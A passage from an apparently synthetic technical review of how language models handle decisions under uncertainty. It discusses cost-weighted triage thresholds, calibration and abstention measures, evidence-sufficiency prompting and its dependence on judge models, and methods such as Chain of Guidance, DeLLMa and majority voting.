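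It is unclear whether the ideas about human decision-making caused the improvement. Both new prompts asked the model to write an analysis before its answer, while the default prompt asked for the answer alone, so writing any analysis might have helped. The recognition-primed prompt added an average of 6.1 percentage points for models that normally answer directly and 2.7 points for those that already reason first, which is consistent with this explanation. However, the study's regression, which compares odds instead of percentage points, found a larger effect for the reasoning models. A prompt asking for an ordinary written analysis of similar length would be the right control.

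### When an instruction is likely to help

These results may be mixed because instructions help most when the task does not specify the method or the criterion. This is an inference from separate studies, none of which tested it directly.

The problem-formulation results fit it best. The models often used the wrong method, but many corrected it once the prompt explained the purpose of the prediction. The sentence that Errica and colleagues added about dates similarly settled a question that the original categories had left unclear.

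The rule-bound cases fit as well, because an instruction to ignore a sad story can change little when the rules require a credit score of 680 and the applicant has 672. Chun and Elkins also tried three borderline cases. In one, a grade appeal, a student had completed 40% of an assignment, and the model had to judge whether this was "substantial progress". An emotional story raised approvals by 8.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to +17.9, though the increase was 50 points for Llama-3-8B and 37 points for Grok. In a loan case where the applicant only just met every numerical limit, all the models approved the loan with or without the story. The grade-appeal result is one of many comparisons and could be chance, but it suggests that irrelevant details may have more influence when the model has to interpret a vague standard. An instruction defining "substantial progress" might then be more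 useful than one telling the model to ignore emotion.

The framing study's scenarios left the criterion open, and its instruction did not supply one. It told the model to disregard the phrasing, but not what profit would justify risking $8,000 or how much of their savings a person should be willing to lose. The instruction removed less than half of the excess disagreement, but because it left out the criterion, this result is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems. Yamin and colleagues did specify how much worse one triage error is than the other, but this had very little effect on some models, so giving the model the missing information is not always enough.

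A simpler explanation is that an open criterion may seem important only because models made more errors on those tasks, which left more to correct. The clearest rule-bound cases were easy, and an instruction cannot improve much on a task that models already do well. Guidance also does not always help when a task is uncertain. In the care-seeking results, GPT-5.2 made many errors and still did not benefit.

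An experiment could separate these explanations by using equally difficult cases with and without a stated criterion. In the startup example, half of the cases would state the possible profit and the largest loss the investor could accept, with figures hard enough to calculate that models make mistakes. The other half would omit the acceptable loss, and an instruction in the system prompt would supply it. Each case would be tested in gain and loss wording, with and without the instruction, and experts would use the same criterion to set the correct answers. If the instruction helped only where the case gave no criterion, the result would support the inference. If it helped equally in both halves, the number of errors to correct would be the better explanation.

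## Instructions to admit uncertainty or withhold advice

A developer can tell a model to admit doubt, ask for missing facts or withhold advice when it is unsure. The instruction helps only if the model holds back in the right cases, which depend on how likely each outcome is and how serious each error would be.

### Consistent choices when outcomes vary

When outcomes are uncertain, consistency means making the same choice whenever the evidence and the values are the same. Suppose two patients send a triage chatbot the same message, and one in five people with those symptoms has an emergency. One of the two turns out to need the emergency department and the other does not. The right advice was still the same for both because the evidence was the same, so a bad outcome does not show that the advice was wrong.

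*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two errors in how models make decisions. A model can change its probability estimate when only the costs have changed, or it can choose an action that does not follow from its own estimate. The researchers asked each model for a probability five times without mentioning costs and averaged the answers. In a new conversation, they presented the same evidence with the cost of each error and asked for both a probability and a decision. They used 200 cases from 20 public datasets and worded each decision in eight ways, such as an insurance purchase or a bet. Small open models, with up to 12 billion parameters, made both errors.

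### The action threshold

The referral threshold given earlier comes from comparing the expected costs of the two choices. Suppose a missed emergency costs 4 and a needless trip to the emergency department costs 1, and let *p* be the probability of an emergency. Sending the patient then has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, and keeping them at home has an expected cost of 4*p*. The two are equal when

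*1 − p = 4p*, which gives *p* = 0.2.

Above 0.2, sending the patient has the lower expected cost.

An operator can state the costs of the two kinds of error in the prompt, but a model may not apply them correctly. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, asked four models to classify 768 patients as having a high or low risk of diabetes. They varied the stated cost ratio from 20:1 to 1:20 and worded it in three ways. The answers changed correctly with the size of the ratio in both directions for only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording. More often, a larger number shifted the answers the same way regardless of which error was described as worse. These are old models, and not all models fail this way. GPT-5.4 came close to the requested priorities in the triage experiments by Yamin, Kelly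 and colleagues.

### Weighting flips by their cost

The loss from a wrong choice is the difference between the two expected costs:

*loss = |4p − (1 − p)| = 5 × |p − 0.2|*.

Near the threshold, it hardly matters which advice the patient gets. At a probability of 0.22, the expected loss is 0.78 for sending the patient in and 0.88 for keeping them at home, so the wrong choice adds only 0.1. At 0.6, the expected losses are 0.4 and 2.4, so the wrong choice adds 2.0.

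A flip rate counts both cases equally. When a model gives different advice for two equivalent messages, one of the answers must be the wrong choice, so an evaluator can assign each flip the loss from that answer. The table shows two invented systems, each tested on 100 pairs of messages.

| System | Pairs with different advice | Chance of an emergency in those pairs | Flip rate | Average loss per pair |
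|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 20 | 22% | 20% | 0.02 |
| E | 5 | 60% | 5% | 0.10 |

System E flips a quarter as often as system D but loses five times as much. The calculation requires a trustworthy probability for each case, taken from recorded outcomes or clinicians' estimates. If evaluators used the model's own estimate, some of its worst mistakes could look minor.

Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) shows how weighting errors differently can change which model ranks higher. The benchmark tests 20 models on 900 synthetic patients, with a penalty of 7 for missing a serious case and 1 for a needless escalation. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 15.0% of serious cases and escalated 16.9% of benign ones, while GPT-5.2 missed 2.0% and escalated 40.4%. A plain average of the two error rates favours Haiku, but under the benchmark's weighting GPT-5.2 scored 60.9 and Haiku 19.9. On this scale,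 100 is perfect and 0 equals flagging the same dangerous condition in everyone. The company, which builds clinical software, calls the 7:1 ratio provisional. Claude Opus 5.5, the top scorer at 73.5, also helped to draft the benchmark's rules, so its ranking needs independent confirmation.

### Measuring confidence and abstention

Calibration error measures the gap between stated and observed probabilities. An evaluator groups cases by stated probability, finds the gap in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose an assistant tells 50 patients that they have a 10% chance of an emergency, and 15 of them (30%) have one. It tells another 50 that their chance is 60%, and 30 of them (60%) have one. The gaps are 20 and 0 percentage points, so the calibration error is 10 percentage points.

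The Brier score is the average of (*stated probability − outcome*)², where the outcome is 1 for an emergency and 0 otherwise. If a patient is told the probability of an emergency is 60%, the squared error is 0.16 if there is an emergency and 0.36 if there is not. Lower scores are better, and both better calibration and better separation of urgent cases from mild ones lower the score.

The next table compares this assistant with two others on the same 100 patients. All three send a patient to the emergency department when the stated probability is above 20%, and the penalties for errors are again 4 and 1.

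| What the assistant tells the two groups | Calibration error | Brier score | Total cost of its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 60% | 10 points | 0.245 | 80 |
| 30% and 60% | 0 | 0.225 | 55 |
| 45% and 45% | 0 | 0.248 | 55 |

The first assistant has a slightly better Brier score than the third but makes worse decisions, because its error puts 50 patients on the wrong side of the threshold. If it had told the second group 80% instead of 60%, the error would have been the same size but changed no decisions. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) also warns that a fixed cost threshold cannot guarantee error rates when the probabilities behind it are poorly calibrated.

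Allowing a model to abstain creates a trade-off between its error rate and the share of cases it answers. For example, a hypothetical assistant could refer every case below a chosen confidence level to a person.

| Confidence needed to answer | Cases answered, out of 100 | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Total cost if a wrong answer costs 5 and a referral 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 1 | 2% | 55 |
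| 70% | 80 | 6 | 7.5% | 50 |
| None | 100 | 15 | 15% | 75 |

The strictest setting has the lowest error rate but not the lowest overall penalty. It would be the best of the three if the penalty for a wrong answer were 20. Plotting the error rate against coverage, the share of questions answered, gives a risk-coverage curve. *UtilityBench* (2026) describes the area under this curve as a common summary. It combines the error rates at every level of coverage but does not account for how harmful each error is.

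Abstention must also be selective. If the assistant referred 50 cases at random, it would answer fewer cases, but the error rate among the rest would stay at about 15%.

### Telling the model to check its evidence

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, July 2026) compared two prompts. The standard prompt told the model to answer a clinical question "as accurately and safely as possible". The evidence-sufficiency prompt told the model to list the evidence it had and lacked, judge whether it had enough, and avoid a definitive diagnosis or treatment if it did not.

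Four models answered the same 300 items under both prompts, which gave 1,200 pairs of replies. The items came from Real-POCQi, a collection of questions that physicians asked during their work; HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians; and MedRBench, a set of diagnostic cases. Afrasyab removed details or test results from many of the items. A language model, GPT-5.4-nano, then judged every reply. It labelled as unsafely overconfident any reply that gave a definitive diagnosis or plan on insufficient or contradictory evidence, without properly admitting uncertainty and asking for what was missing.

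| Model | Unsafe replies, standard prompt | Unsafe replies, evidence-sufficiency prompt | Reduction in points (95% interval) | Change in correct diagnoses on complete cases, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 15.3% | 43.0 (37.0 to 49.0) | −7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 50.7% | 30.0 (24.0 to 36.3) | −58 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 27.0% | 19.3 (13.3 to 25.3) | −2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% | 5.7% | 6.3 (2.0 to 10.7) | −10 |
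| All four | 49.3% | 24.7% | 24.7 (21.8 to 27.7) | −30 |

The reply changed from unsafe to safe in 348 pairs and from safe to unsafe in 52. The rate of unsafe replies fell by 31.3 points on Real-POCQi, 19.9 on HealthBench and 16.9 on MedRBench. Two rewordings of the instruction, tested on Claude and GPT-5.5, worked about as well as the original.

The study also had good controls. The evidence-sufficiency prompt required four section headings, and a judge might favour replies that contain them. Afrasyab therefore tested the headings without the instruction to hold back, and the headings with an instruction to commit to a definitive answer. On a subset of 480 replies per prompt, the unsafe rate was 46.7% with the standard prompt, 37.7% with the headings alone, 22.9% with the full instruction and 79.8% with the instruction to commit. The headings accounted for 9.0 points of the improvement and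 the instruction to hold back for another 14.8.

With the instruction, the share of replies that asked for missing information also rose from 10.6% to 63.8%, and the share that recommended potentially harmful treatment fell from 13.2% to 3.3%. However, only 19.4% identified the evidence that Afrasyab had removed, up from 8.3%, so the models often asked for more information without asking for the missing item.

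### How much of the gain depends on the judge

Afrasyab had a second model, Claude Sonnet 5, judge the same 1,200 pairs. Its labels showed a reduction of 13.1 points, about half as large as the first model's labels showed. Of the 3,534 replies both models judged, GPT-5.4-nano labelled 1,147 unsafe that Sonnet labelled safe, and the reverse happened only 15 times.

Physicians mostly agreed with Sonnet. In a blind review of 120 replies, the majority of physicians rated 6.7% unsafe, while GPT-5.4-nano rated 44% unsafe. Two physicians also reviewed replies that the models had rated differently, and they agreed with Sonnet on all 46 they could judge. Afrasyab had excluded a third physician's ratings from this part because they looked unreliable. GPT-5.4-nano rarely missed a reply that physicians considered unsafe, but a separate sample with more risky replies contained only six such cases, so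 its miss rate is uncertain.

A judge that wrongly flags the same share of safe replies under both prompts would understate the benefit, just as a grader that always misses the same share of errors does. But GPT-5.4-nano's share probably differed between the prompts. The physicians' review implies that it wrongly flagged about 40% of safe replies. It also caught nearly all the unsafe ones, so at that rate it would flag at least about 40% of all replies. Yet it flagged only 24.7% under the evidence-sufficiency prompt. Unless the reviewed replies were unrepresentative, it must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe replies under that prompt.

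Some of the 24.7-point gain therefore probably comes from replies that physicians would have considered safe under either prompt. The same problem seems to affect the complete cases, which were supposed to contain enough evidence for a diagnosis. GPT-5.4-nano labelled 64.0% of the replies to them unsafe under the standard prompt.

The controls are still good evidence that the instruction changed the models' behaviour in the intended direction. The size of the safety gain is much less certain. If the 120 reviewed replies were typical and came equally from the two prompts, the standard prompt's true unsafe rate was at most about 13%, so the instruction could have reduced it by no more than about 13 percentage points.

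### The cost of withholding a useful answer

On complete cases with a known diagnosis, the share of correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%, while abstention rose from 12.7% to 46.4%. Gemini accounted for much of this, dropping from 75% correct to 17%. The simple average of the four models' losses is only about 19 points, so the pooled 30-point drop seems to include more Gemini cases than cases from the other models. A single language model scored these diagnoses too, and no physician checked its scores.

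Whether the instruction is worthwhile depends on the model and on how often information is missing. Suppose the figures are accurate and half of a service's cases are incomplete. For Gemini, the instruction would prevent 30 unsafe replies for every 58 correct diagnoses it lost, so it would be worthwhile only if an unsafe reply were at least about twice as bad as a lost diagnosis. If only one case in ten were incomplete, that threshold would rise to about 17 times. For Claude, with half the cases incomplete, the instruction would be worthwhile even if an unsafe reply were only a fifth as bad. All these ratios would be higher if the true safety gains are smaller.

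### Medical questions with no right answer

Multiple-choice questions largely avoid the judging problem, because a program can count how often a model selects an option. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from half of 990 medical exam questions. Both of their prompts allowed the model to abstain, and the safety prompt required it to abstain unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct.

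With the instruction, the share of unanswerable questions on which the models still chose an option fell from about 70% to 48%, averaged over five models. Grok 3 improved most, from 75% to 29% on the American exam questions, but it also became less accurate on questions that had a right answer. The other four models lost an average of one percentage point of accuracy on those questions. This loss was much smaller than in Afrasyab's study, although the models, prompts and tasks all differed.

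The same researchers found smaller gains on 861 open-ended health questions, where a similar instruction reduced inappropriate answers by 4 to 8 percentage points. Without the instruction, models were better at recognising urgency than missing information. When a question lacked important context but sounded harmless, they answered directly 73% to 96% of the time. When it lacked context but suggested an emergency, they failed to escalate appropriately 5% to 36% of the time. GPT-5.4 judged these replies and was one of the five models tested, so the comparison between models may be biased.

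The safety instruction was least adequate on 191 questions that physicians designed to provoke unsafe answers. Even with the instruction, every model answered more than half of them inappropriately. One question described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and asked for notes to discharge the child with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed this plan both with and without the instruction.

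The exam version of the prompt included the rule that "it is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess", which is reasonable for an exam but not for triage. If a patient with a 60% chance of an emergency gets no advice and stays at home, the expected loss is 2.4, compared with 0.4 for going to the emergency department. Withholding advice is safe only if something safe happens next, such as a nurse taking over the call. The same applies to the "uncertain" answers in the framing study, where most changes of advice were into or out of that category.

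Other studies found that giving models an option to abstain is often not enough to make them abstain. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) removed the correct answer from medical questions and added the option "I abstain", which they presented as a safety-critical choice. Leading models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question. Without the question, a model has no evidence for the treatment it picks, so this behaviour cannot reflect a reasonable threshold for abstaining. It may reflect a habit of always answering exam questions, which would make the result less informative about ordinary conversations with patients.

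Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, removed essential details from medical exam questions. Adding an option to abstain affected the models' uncertainty more than removing the details did. Worked examples and instructions to reason step by step barely changed how often models abstained.

People who reviewed a sample of the altered questions thought the model should abstain on 77.55% of them. When the model abstained, they agreed with it 71.43% of the time, but it abstained in only 13.16% of the cases where they thought it should. Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily, but their percentages suggest a less favourable reading. They match a sample of 49 questions in which the model abstained on 5 of the 38 that called for it and 2 of the 11 that did not. If those are the counts, the model abstained no more often when it should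 have than when it should not have, although the sample is too small to tell whether it was abstaining at random.

*CLEAR* (2026) tested 17 models on medical questions without a correct answer and found that they abstained less when the option to abstain read "I don't know" or asked for assistance than when it read "none of the above". When the only choices were a wrong answer and a request for assistance, the models asked for assistance only 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from choosing at random.

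An instruction to abstain can also make models too cautious. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tested whether models can tell when missing information justifies the answer "no". For example, warfarin's absence from a complete list of a patient's medicines shows that the patient does not take it, but its absence from a partial list does not. An instruction to abstain reduced unjustified "no" answers but increased unjustified "unknown" answers. It made the models less willing to answer in general without improving their ability to recognise which lists are complete.

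### A separate rule for deciding whether to answer

The alternative is an outside check: a program compares the model's confidence score with a fixed cut-off and decides whether to use its answer.

*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) uses the costs of errors and human review to decide when a program should refer a help-desk request to a person. Sending a request to the right team costs 0, having a person sort it costs 1, and sending it to the wrong team costs 5. If the program's answer is right with probability *q*, using it has an expected cost of 5 × (1 − *q*). This is below 1 when *q* is above 0.8, so the program should use answers with more than 80% confidence and refer the rest. The costs are illustrative, and each organisation would have to estimate its own.

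In triage, the rule needs two cut-offs. Suppose a call with a nurse has an expected loss of 0.5 and always leads to the right decision. Staying at home has an expected loss of 4*p*, which is below 0.5 when *p* is under 12.5%. Going to the emergency department has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, which is below 0.5 when *p* is over 50%. The program should refer patients between those two values to the nurse. If the call's expected loss were above 0.8, it would never be worthwhile, because the better of the other two choices never exceeds that.

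A coded rule always treats the same score the same way, and an operator can adjust the threshold without rewriting a prompt. The rule can also make the cautious action the default. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) describes a filter that allows a message only if its danger score is below the threshold, so it blocks uncertain messages along with dangerous ones.

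However, a confidently wrong model will pass any cut-off, and a model whose estimate changes from 10% to 60% with the patient's wording will still give inconsistent advice. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues found that some models change their estimates when the prompt mentions costs, so it may help to ask for the probability first. The operator would then need to check the estimates against outcomes in similar patients.

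A program can also measure uncertainty from a model's probabilities instead of its stated confidence. Machcha and colleagues tested conformal prediction, which turns these probabilities into a list of plausible answers. Using questions with known answers, they set a cut-off that the right answer's probability reached 90% of the time. For a new question, the list includes every option that reaches this cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.15 and the model gives four options probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, the list contains the first two. For most models, longer lists went with lower accuracy, so a program could refer any case with more than one answer on its list. The 90% figure is an average over questions similar to those used to set the cut-off, and does not apply to each patient separately.

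A single score also does not show whether another question would help. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of an emergency, and the best immediate choice has an expected loss of 0.8. The assistant could ask whether the patient can finish a sentence without stopping for breath. If a quarter of such patients say no, and 65% of those have an emergency compared with 5% of the others, the expected loss after asking falls to about 0.24. The question is worthwhile if the delay and effort add less than about 0.56 to that loss.

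One developer has proposed a general rule for choosing between answering, asking, gathering information and deferring according to expected value. The developer withheld the equations and implementation and gave no figures, so the proposal is not evidence that the rule works. In practice, the difficult part would be estimating how informative each question is.

None of these studies compared an instruction with a separate rule on the same cases. The closest evidence comes from Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, who replaced one or both error costs in their prompts with irrelevant sentences of similar length. They retrained small models to name the missing cost and decline to decide. These models learned to recognise incomplete cases but made worse decisions on complete ones. Using one retrained model to check for missing costs and another to decide gave the best overall accuracy for five of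 six models. This supports separating the two tasks, but the method required retraining.

A direct test would set the rule's cut-off so that the rule and the instructed model answered the same share of cases, then compare their harm-weighted errors. If the shares differed, the method that abstained more would usually appear more accurate.

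## Guidance that leads the model through several steps

Some guidance layers use a sequence of prompts instead of a single instruction. Chain of Guidance prompts the model with several wordings of a question and has it choose among its answers, so that its final answer depends less on the wording. DeLLMa has the model estimate probabilities and preferences separately, and a program combines them into a recommendation.

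### Chain of Guidance

Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025) give an example of the problem in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*. Llama 2 7B, a small open model, correctly answered January when they asked "When is the Earth closest to the Sun?" but answered July when they asked "At what point is the Earth nearest to the Sun?"

Their method has four steps:

1. A model rewrites the question in four ways: with synonyms, with different word forms, with a different sentence structure and with different conjunctions.
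2. The model under test answers each version separately.
3. It shortens each answer to one or two words.
4. It sees each version of the question again, this time with the short answers as a list of options, and picks the one that seems most correct. It can also reply that it doesn't know.

Answering one user this way would take about 15 calls to the model instead of one: four to reword the question, five to answer all the versions, five to shorten the answers and one to choose.

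The published procedure also adds the original correct answer to the list of options. This is reasonable for producing consistent training examples from questions with known answers, which was one of the researchers' aims. A patient's question has no known answer, so a live service would have to skip this step.

The researchers tested the method on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. They added four rewordings of each question, and nine models answered the resulting 4,085 questions. A separate classifier scored whether one answer entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. The researchers averaged these scores with the semantic consistency formula given earlier.

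| Model | Entailment score, direct questions | Entailment score, Chain of Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.5% | 57.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 41.5% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4 | 48.2% | 90.0% |

All nine models improved by 26 to 49 percentage points. Newer models have long since replaced them, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

### How a shared list raises agreement

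With direct questions, the model writes five free-text answers, which can differ in many ways. In the last step of Chain of Guidance, it instead chooses from a handful of options, so its answers can match even if it has no information about the subject. Two random picks would match 25% of the time with four options and 50% of the time with two. If the model always picked the first option and the order stayed the same, its answers would match every time.

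Answer length can also affect the scores. Raj and colleagues found that their measures can give a low score to a long answer that means the same as the correct one, so shortening the answers may raise the score even if the model's position does not change. Entailment correlated fairly well with human judgment (0.73) in a sample of 100 pairs that three volunteers labelled, but those answers came from the Chain of Guidance condition.

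Two further arms would separate these effects. In one, the model would shorten its answers without choosing from a list. In the other, it would choose from a list of plausible answers written by someone else. If either produced most of the gain, the full procedure would be unnecessary. The researchers also mention taking a majority vote and giving one fixed answer to every version of a question, which would be perfectly consistent, but they tested neither.

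The prompting experiment measured only agreement, so it does not show whether the chosen answers were right. The description also does not make fully clear whether the correct answer was on the list. One passage describes choosing among the model's answers to the five versions but also refers to the procedure that adds the original answer. If the correct answer was on the list, some of the agreement may have come from models recognising it.

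### Retraining on Chain of Guidance answers

Raj and colleagues also used GPT-4's Chain of Guidance answers to retrain smaller models. Retraining changes a model's weights, so the results are not evidence about a guidance layer. The next table shows Llama 2 7B before and after retraining that adjusts a small number of added parameters. People judged which answers were correct.

| Version | Entailment score | Correct answers | Pairs with both answers correct |
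|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.218 | 0.499 | 0.326 |
| Retrained without Chain of Guidance data | 0.232 | 0.523 | 0.325 |
| Retrained with Chain of Guidance data | 0.265 | 0.531 | 0.347 |

Accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points, but ordinary retraining accounts for 2.4 of them. The test used about 82 questions, each in five versions, so the remaining 0.8 points amount to roughly three answers. When one answer in a pair was correct, the other was also correct about 65% of the time, both in the original model and after retraining on Chain of Guidance data. The higher accuracy alone would therefore produce about the same increase in the share of pairs with two correct answers.

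The paper's claim that retraining more than doubled consistency is based on a more extensive form that updates all the weights. This retraining raised Llama 3 8B's entailment score from 0.216 to 0.501 without Chain of Guidance data and to 0.531 with it, so most of that gain did not depend on Chain of Guidance either.

### DeLLMa and expected utility

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, wanted models to make better choices when outcomes are uncertain. Their method follows classical decision theory:

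1. The model lists unknown factors that could affect the result, such as next year's weather, and a few possible values for each.
2. The model rates each value on a six-point scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". A program converts these words to numbers and rescales them so that the probabilities for each factor add up to one.
3. The program draws scenarios at random according to these probabilities and pairs each scenario with each possible action. The model ranks the pairs in small batches by how well they serve the user's goal, and the program turns the rankings into utility scores.
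4. The program averages each action's utility over the scenarios and recommends the action with the highest average.

The average in the last step estimates

*expected utility of an action = Σ (probability of a scenario × utility of the action in that scenario)*.

Suppose a farmer is choosing between avocados and pears, and the only unknown is whether there will be a drought. In this invented example, the utilities are profits in thousands of dollars.

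| | Normal year | Drought |
|---|---|---|
| Avocados | 100 | 20 |
| Pears | 70 | 60 |

If the chance of a drought is 30%, avocados have an expected profit of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76, and pears have an expected profit of 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 60 = 67. Avocados are the better choice as long as the chance of a drought is below 3 in 7, or about 43%.

| Error in an elicited number | Avocados | Pears | Recommendation |
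|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 67 | Avocados |
| Chance of a drought is 50% instead of 30% | 60 | 65 | Pears |
| Avocados lose 20 in a drought instead of earning 20 | 64 | 67 | Pears |

The program's arithmetic is correct in every row, but either wrong number leads to the wrong crop. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) makes the general point that different losses can explain the same choice if the probabilities also differ. A farmer who saw only the recommendation "pears" could not tell which number was wrong. DeLLMa has the advantage of recording both, so the farmer could check the first against weather records and the second against past accounts.

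### Errors that come from the procedure

The program can also introduce errors. Suppose the model rates a normal year "likely" and a drought "somewhat likely". If the developer has set these words to 0.8 and 0.5, the chance of a drought becomes 0.5 ÷ 1.3, or 38%, and the program recommends avocados. If the developer has set them to 0.7 and 0.6, the same ratings give a 46% chance of drought, and the program recommends pears.

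DeLLMa also treats the unknown factors as independent to keep the calculation simple. Suppose a drought and high fruit prices each have a 30% chance. The program calculates a 9% chance of both, even if droughts cause shortages and the two nearly always occur together.

The rankings raise a more serious problem for high-stakes decisions. DeLLMa converts them with the Bradley–Terry model, which finds scores *u* such that

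*chance that outcome i ranks above outcome j = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(uᵢ − uⱼ))*.

A ranking shows which outcome the model prefers, but not by how much. Losing $1,000 and losing the farm could both come last in their batches. The fitted scores estimate the size of a difference only indirectly, from how often one outcome ranks above another. In triage, a patient's death would rank below a wasted evening, but the decision depends on how much worse it is. An operator would do better to state directly how bad each outcome is, as in the cost-based threshold for emergency referral.

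### Tests of DeLLMa

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 120 farming problems and 120 stock problems. In each farming problem, the model uses a government report from September 2021 to choose which of two to seven fruits to plant. The right answer is the fruit with the highest price times yield in the following year. In each stock problem, the model gets 24 months of prices and predicts which stock will gain most in December 2023.

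GPT-4 with DeLLMa's best settings chose correctly in 73.3% of the farming problems and 64.2% of the stock problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 33.3% and 35.0% when the researchers asked it directly, at a similar cost. Random guessing would score about 30% on the farming problems.

These 120 farming problems are every combination of the same seven fruits, and the outcomes all come from one year, so they amount to far fewer than 120 independent tests. The best fruit appears in 63 problems, so a rule that always chose it when available would score at least 52.5%. A rule that otherwise chose the second-best fruit when available would score at least 78%, which is higher than DeLLMa's score. The stock problems similarly cover seven stocks in a single month. DeLLMa's large lead could therefore come from one or two better judgments per dataset.

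It is also unclear whether the elicited probabilities helped. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with equal probabilities, GPT-4's accuracy on the farming problems fell from 60.0% to 58.3%, a difference of two problems. Both versions used fewer scenarios than the best settings. Gemini 1.5 also lost only 1.7 points, while Claude 3 lost 8.3. For GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, most of the benefit probably came from comparing actions across many scenarios, whatever their probabilities.

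In *DecisionFlow*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) later ran DeLLMa on GPT-4o alongside their own method, also called DecisionFlow. Their method has the model list the attributes of each action, weight them, drop the unimportant ones and calculate a score. The table averages accuracy over the farming and stock problems. The DeLLMa figures for GPT-4 come from the original study.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
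|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 27.5% | 38.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.8% | 40.4% |
| DeLLMa, using full rankings | 65.8% | 30.8% |
| DeLLMa, using only the top choice in each batch | 64.6% | 35.4% |
| DecisionFlow | 70.0% | 70.7% |

On GPT-4o, DeLLMa did worse than asking the question directly. Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned DeLLMa for the newer model, and both studies share the dataset's weakness. Still, an operator should not assume that a procedure that helped one model will help its successor. DecisionFlow also depends on elicited numbers. Three people reviewed 80 of its cases and found that the step that assigns weights and removes attributes was the least accurate.

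*PlanU* (2025), which proposes a competing method, tested DeLLMa on Mistral-7B in a block-stacking task where actions have random results. DeLLMa outperformed two other reasoning methods on short tasks but did worse as tasks required more steps. Liu and colleagues designed DeLLMa for single decisions, so this result mostly shows a limit on where the method applies.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tested the calculation step more directly, using smaller models. They compared a prompt that asked only for a probability and an action with one that told the model to estimate the probability, match the payoffs to the actions and compare the actions' expected values. With the shorter prompt, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted its stated probability. The longer prompt reduced this to 5–8% for three of the six models, but the others still made the error often. It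 also did not reliably stop the models' probabilities from shifting when the payoffs appeared. Leaving the final calculation to a program, as DeLLMa does, would prevent the contradictions but not the shifts.

### Majority voting

A simpler way to use repeated calls is to ask the same question several times and return the most common answer. Suppose the question has two possible answers and the runs are independent. The table shows one patient for whom a single run is usually right and another for whom it is usually wrong.

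| Chance that one run is right | Chance that a vote of 5 is right | Chance that a vote of 15 is right | Disagreement between two single runs | Disagreement between two votes of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 99.6% | 32% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 6% | 0.4% | 32% | 0.8% |

Voting makes the advice equally consistent for both patients. It removes random errors for the first patient, but most runs make the same error for the second, so there it removes the occasional right answer. If 70% of a service's patients were like the first and 30% like the second, accuracy would rise from 62% with single runs to 69.8% with votes across 15 runs, but more runs could never raise it above 70%.

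In the asthma case from Fraile Navarro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency level in only 4 of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter. At that rate, a majority vote across five runs would choose it about 3% of the time. If the physicians' emergency rating is right, voting would make the model's advice more consistent but also more dangerous.

Voting has not reliably improved accuracy on the fruit and stock problems. Liu and colleagues found that all the runs often agreed even at higher temperatures, so voting could correct little. Chen and colleagues compared voting with asking once. Voting raised average accuracy from 50.0% to 56.7% for Llama 3.1 8B but lowered it from 31.3% to 24.6% for Qwen2.5 14B.

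A majority vote is also the wrong standard when one error is much worse than the other. Suppose each run detects a particular emergency 40% of the time. A majority of five runs would detect it 32% of the time, but at least one would do so 92% of the time. A service could therefore refer the patient if any run recommends the emergency department. This rule would also cause more needless referrals. If a single run sends a patient with a mild illness to the emergency department 5% of the time, the rule would do so 23% of the time.

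Chain of Guidance differs from voting because its last step can choose a minority answer. If four versions of the question about the Sun produced "July" and one produced "January", a vote would return July, but the model might recognise January as correct when it saw both. It might also choose a plausible mistake over a correct majority answer. Only a comparison of the two methods on the same sets of answers would show which happens more often. With DeLLMa, voting over repeated runs would reduce the variation caused by random scenarios, but it would not correct a drought estimate that is too high every time.

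### Jadad's five-layer architecture

Jadad tried to guide the person as well as the model. His architecture is a set of working rules for business decisions whose results become known only after someone has committed the money. It has five layers:

1. The person and the model each watch for their own typical errors, such as attachment to past investments or a tendency to flatter.
2. Each tries to stop their own errors from reinforcing the other's.
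3. They challenge and correct each other's reasoning.
4. They check whether the collaboration has drifted into false agreement.
5. They consider who else the decision could harm, and agree on conditions for stopping.

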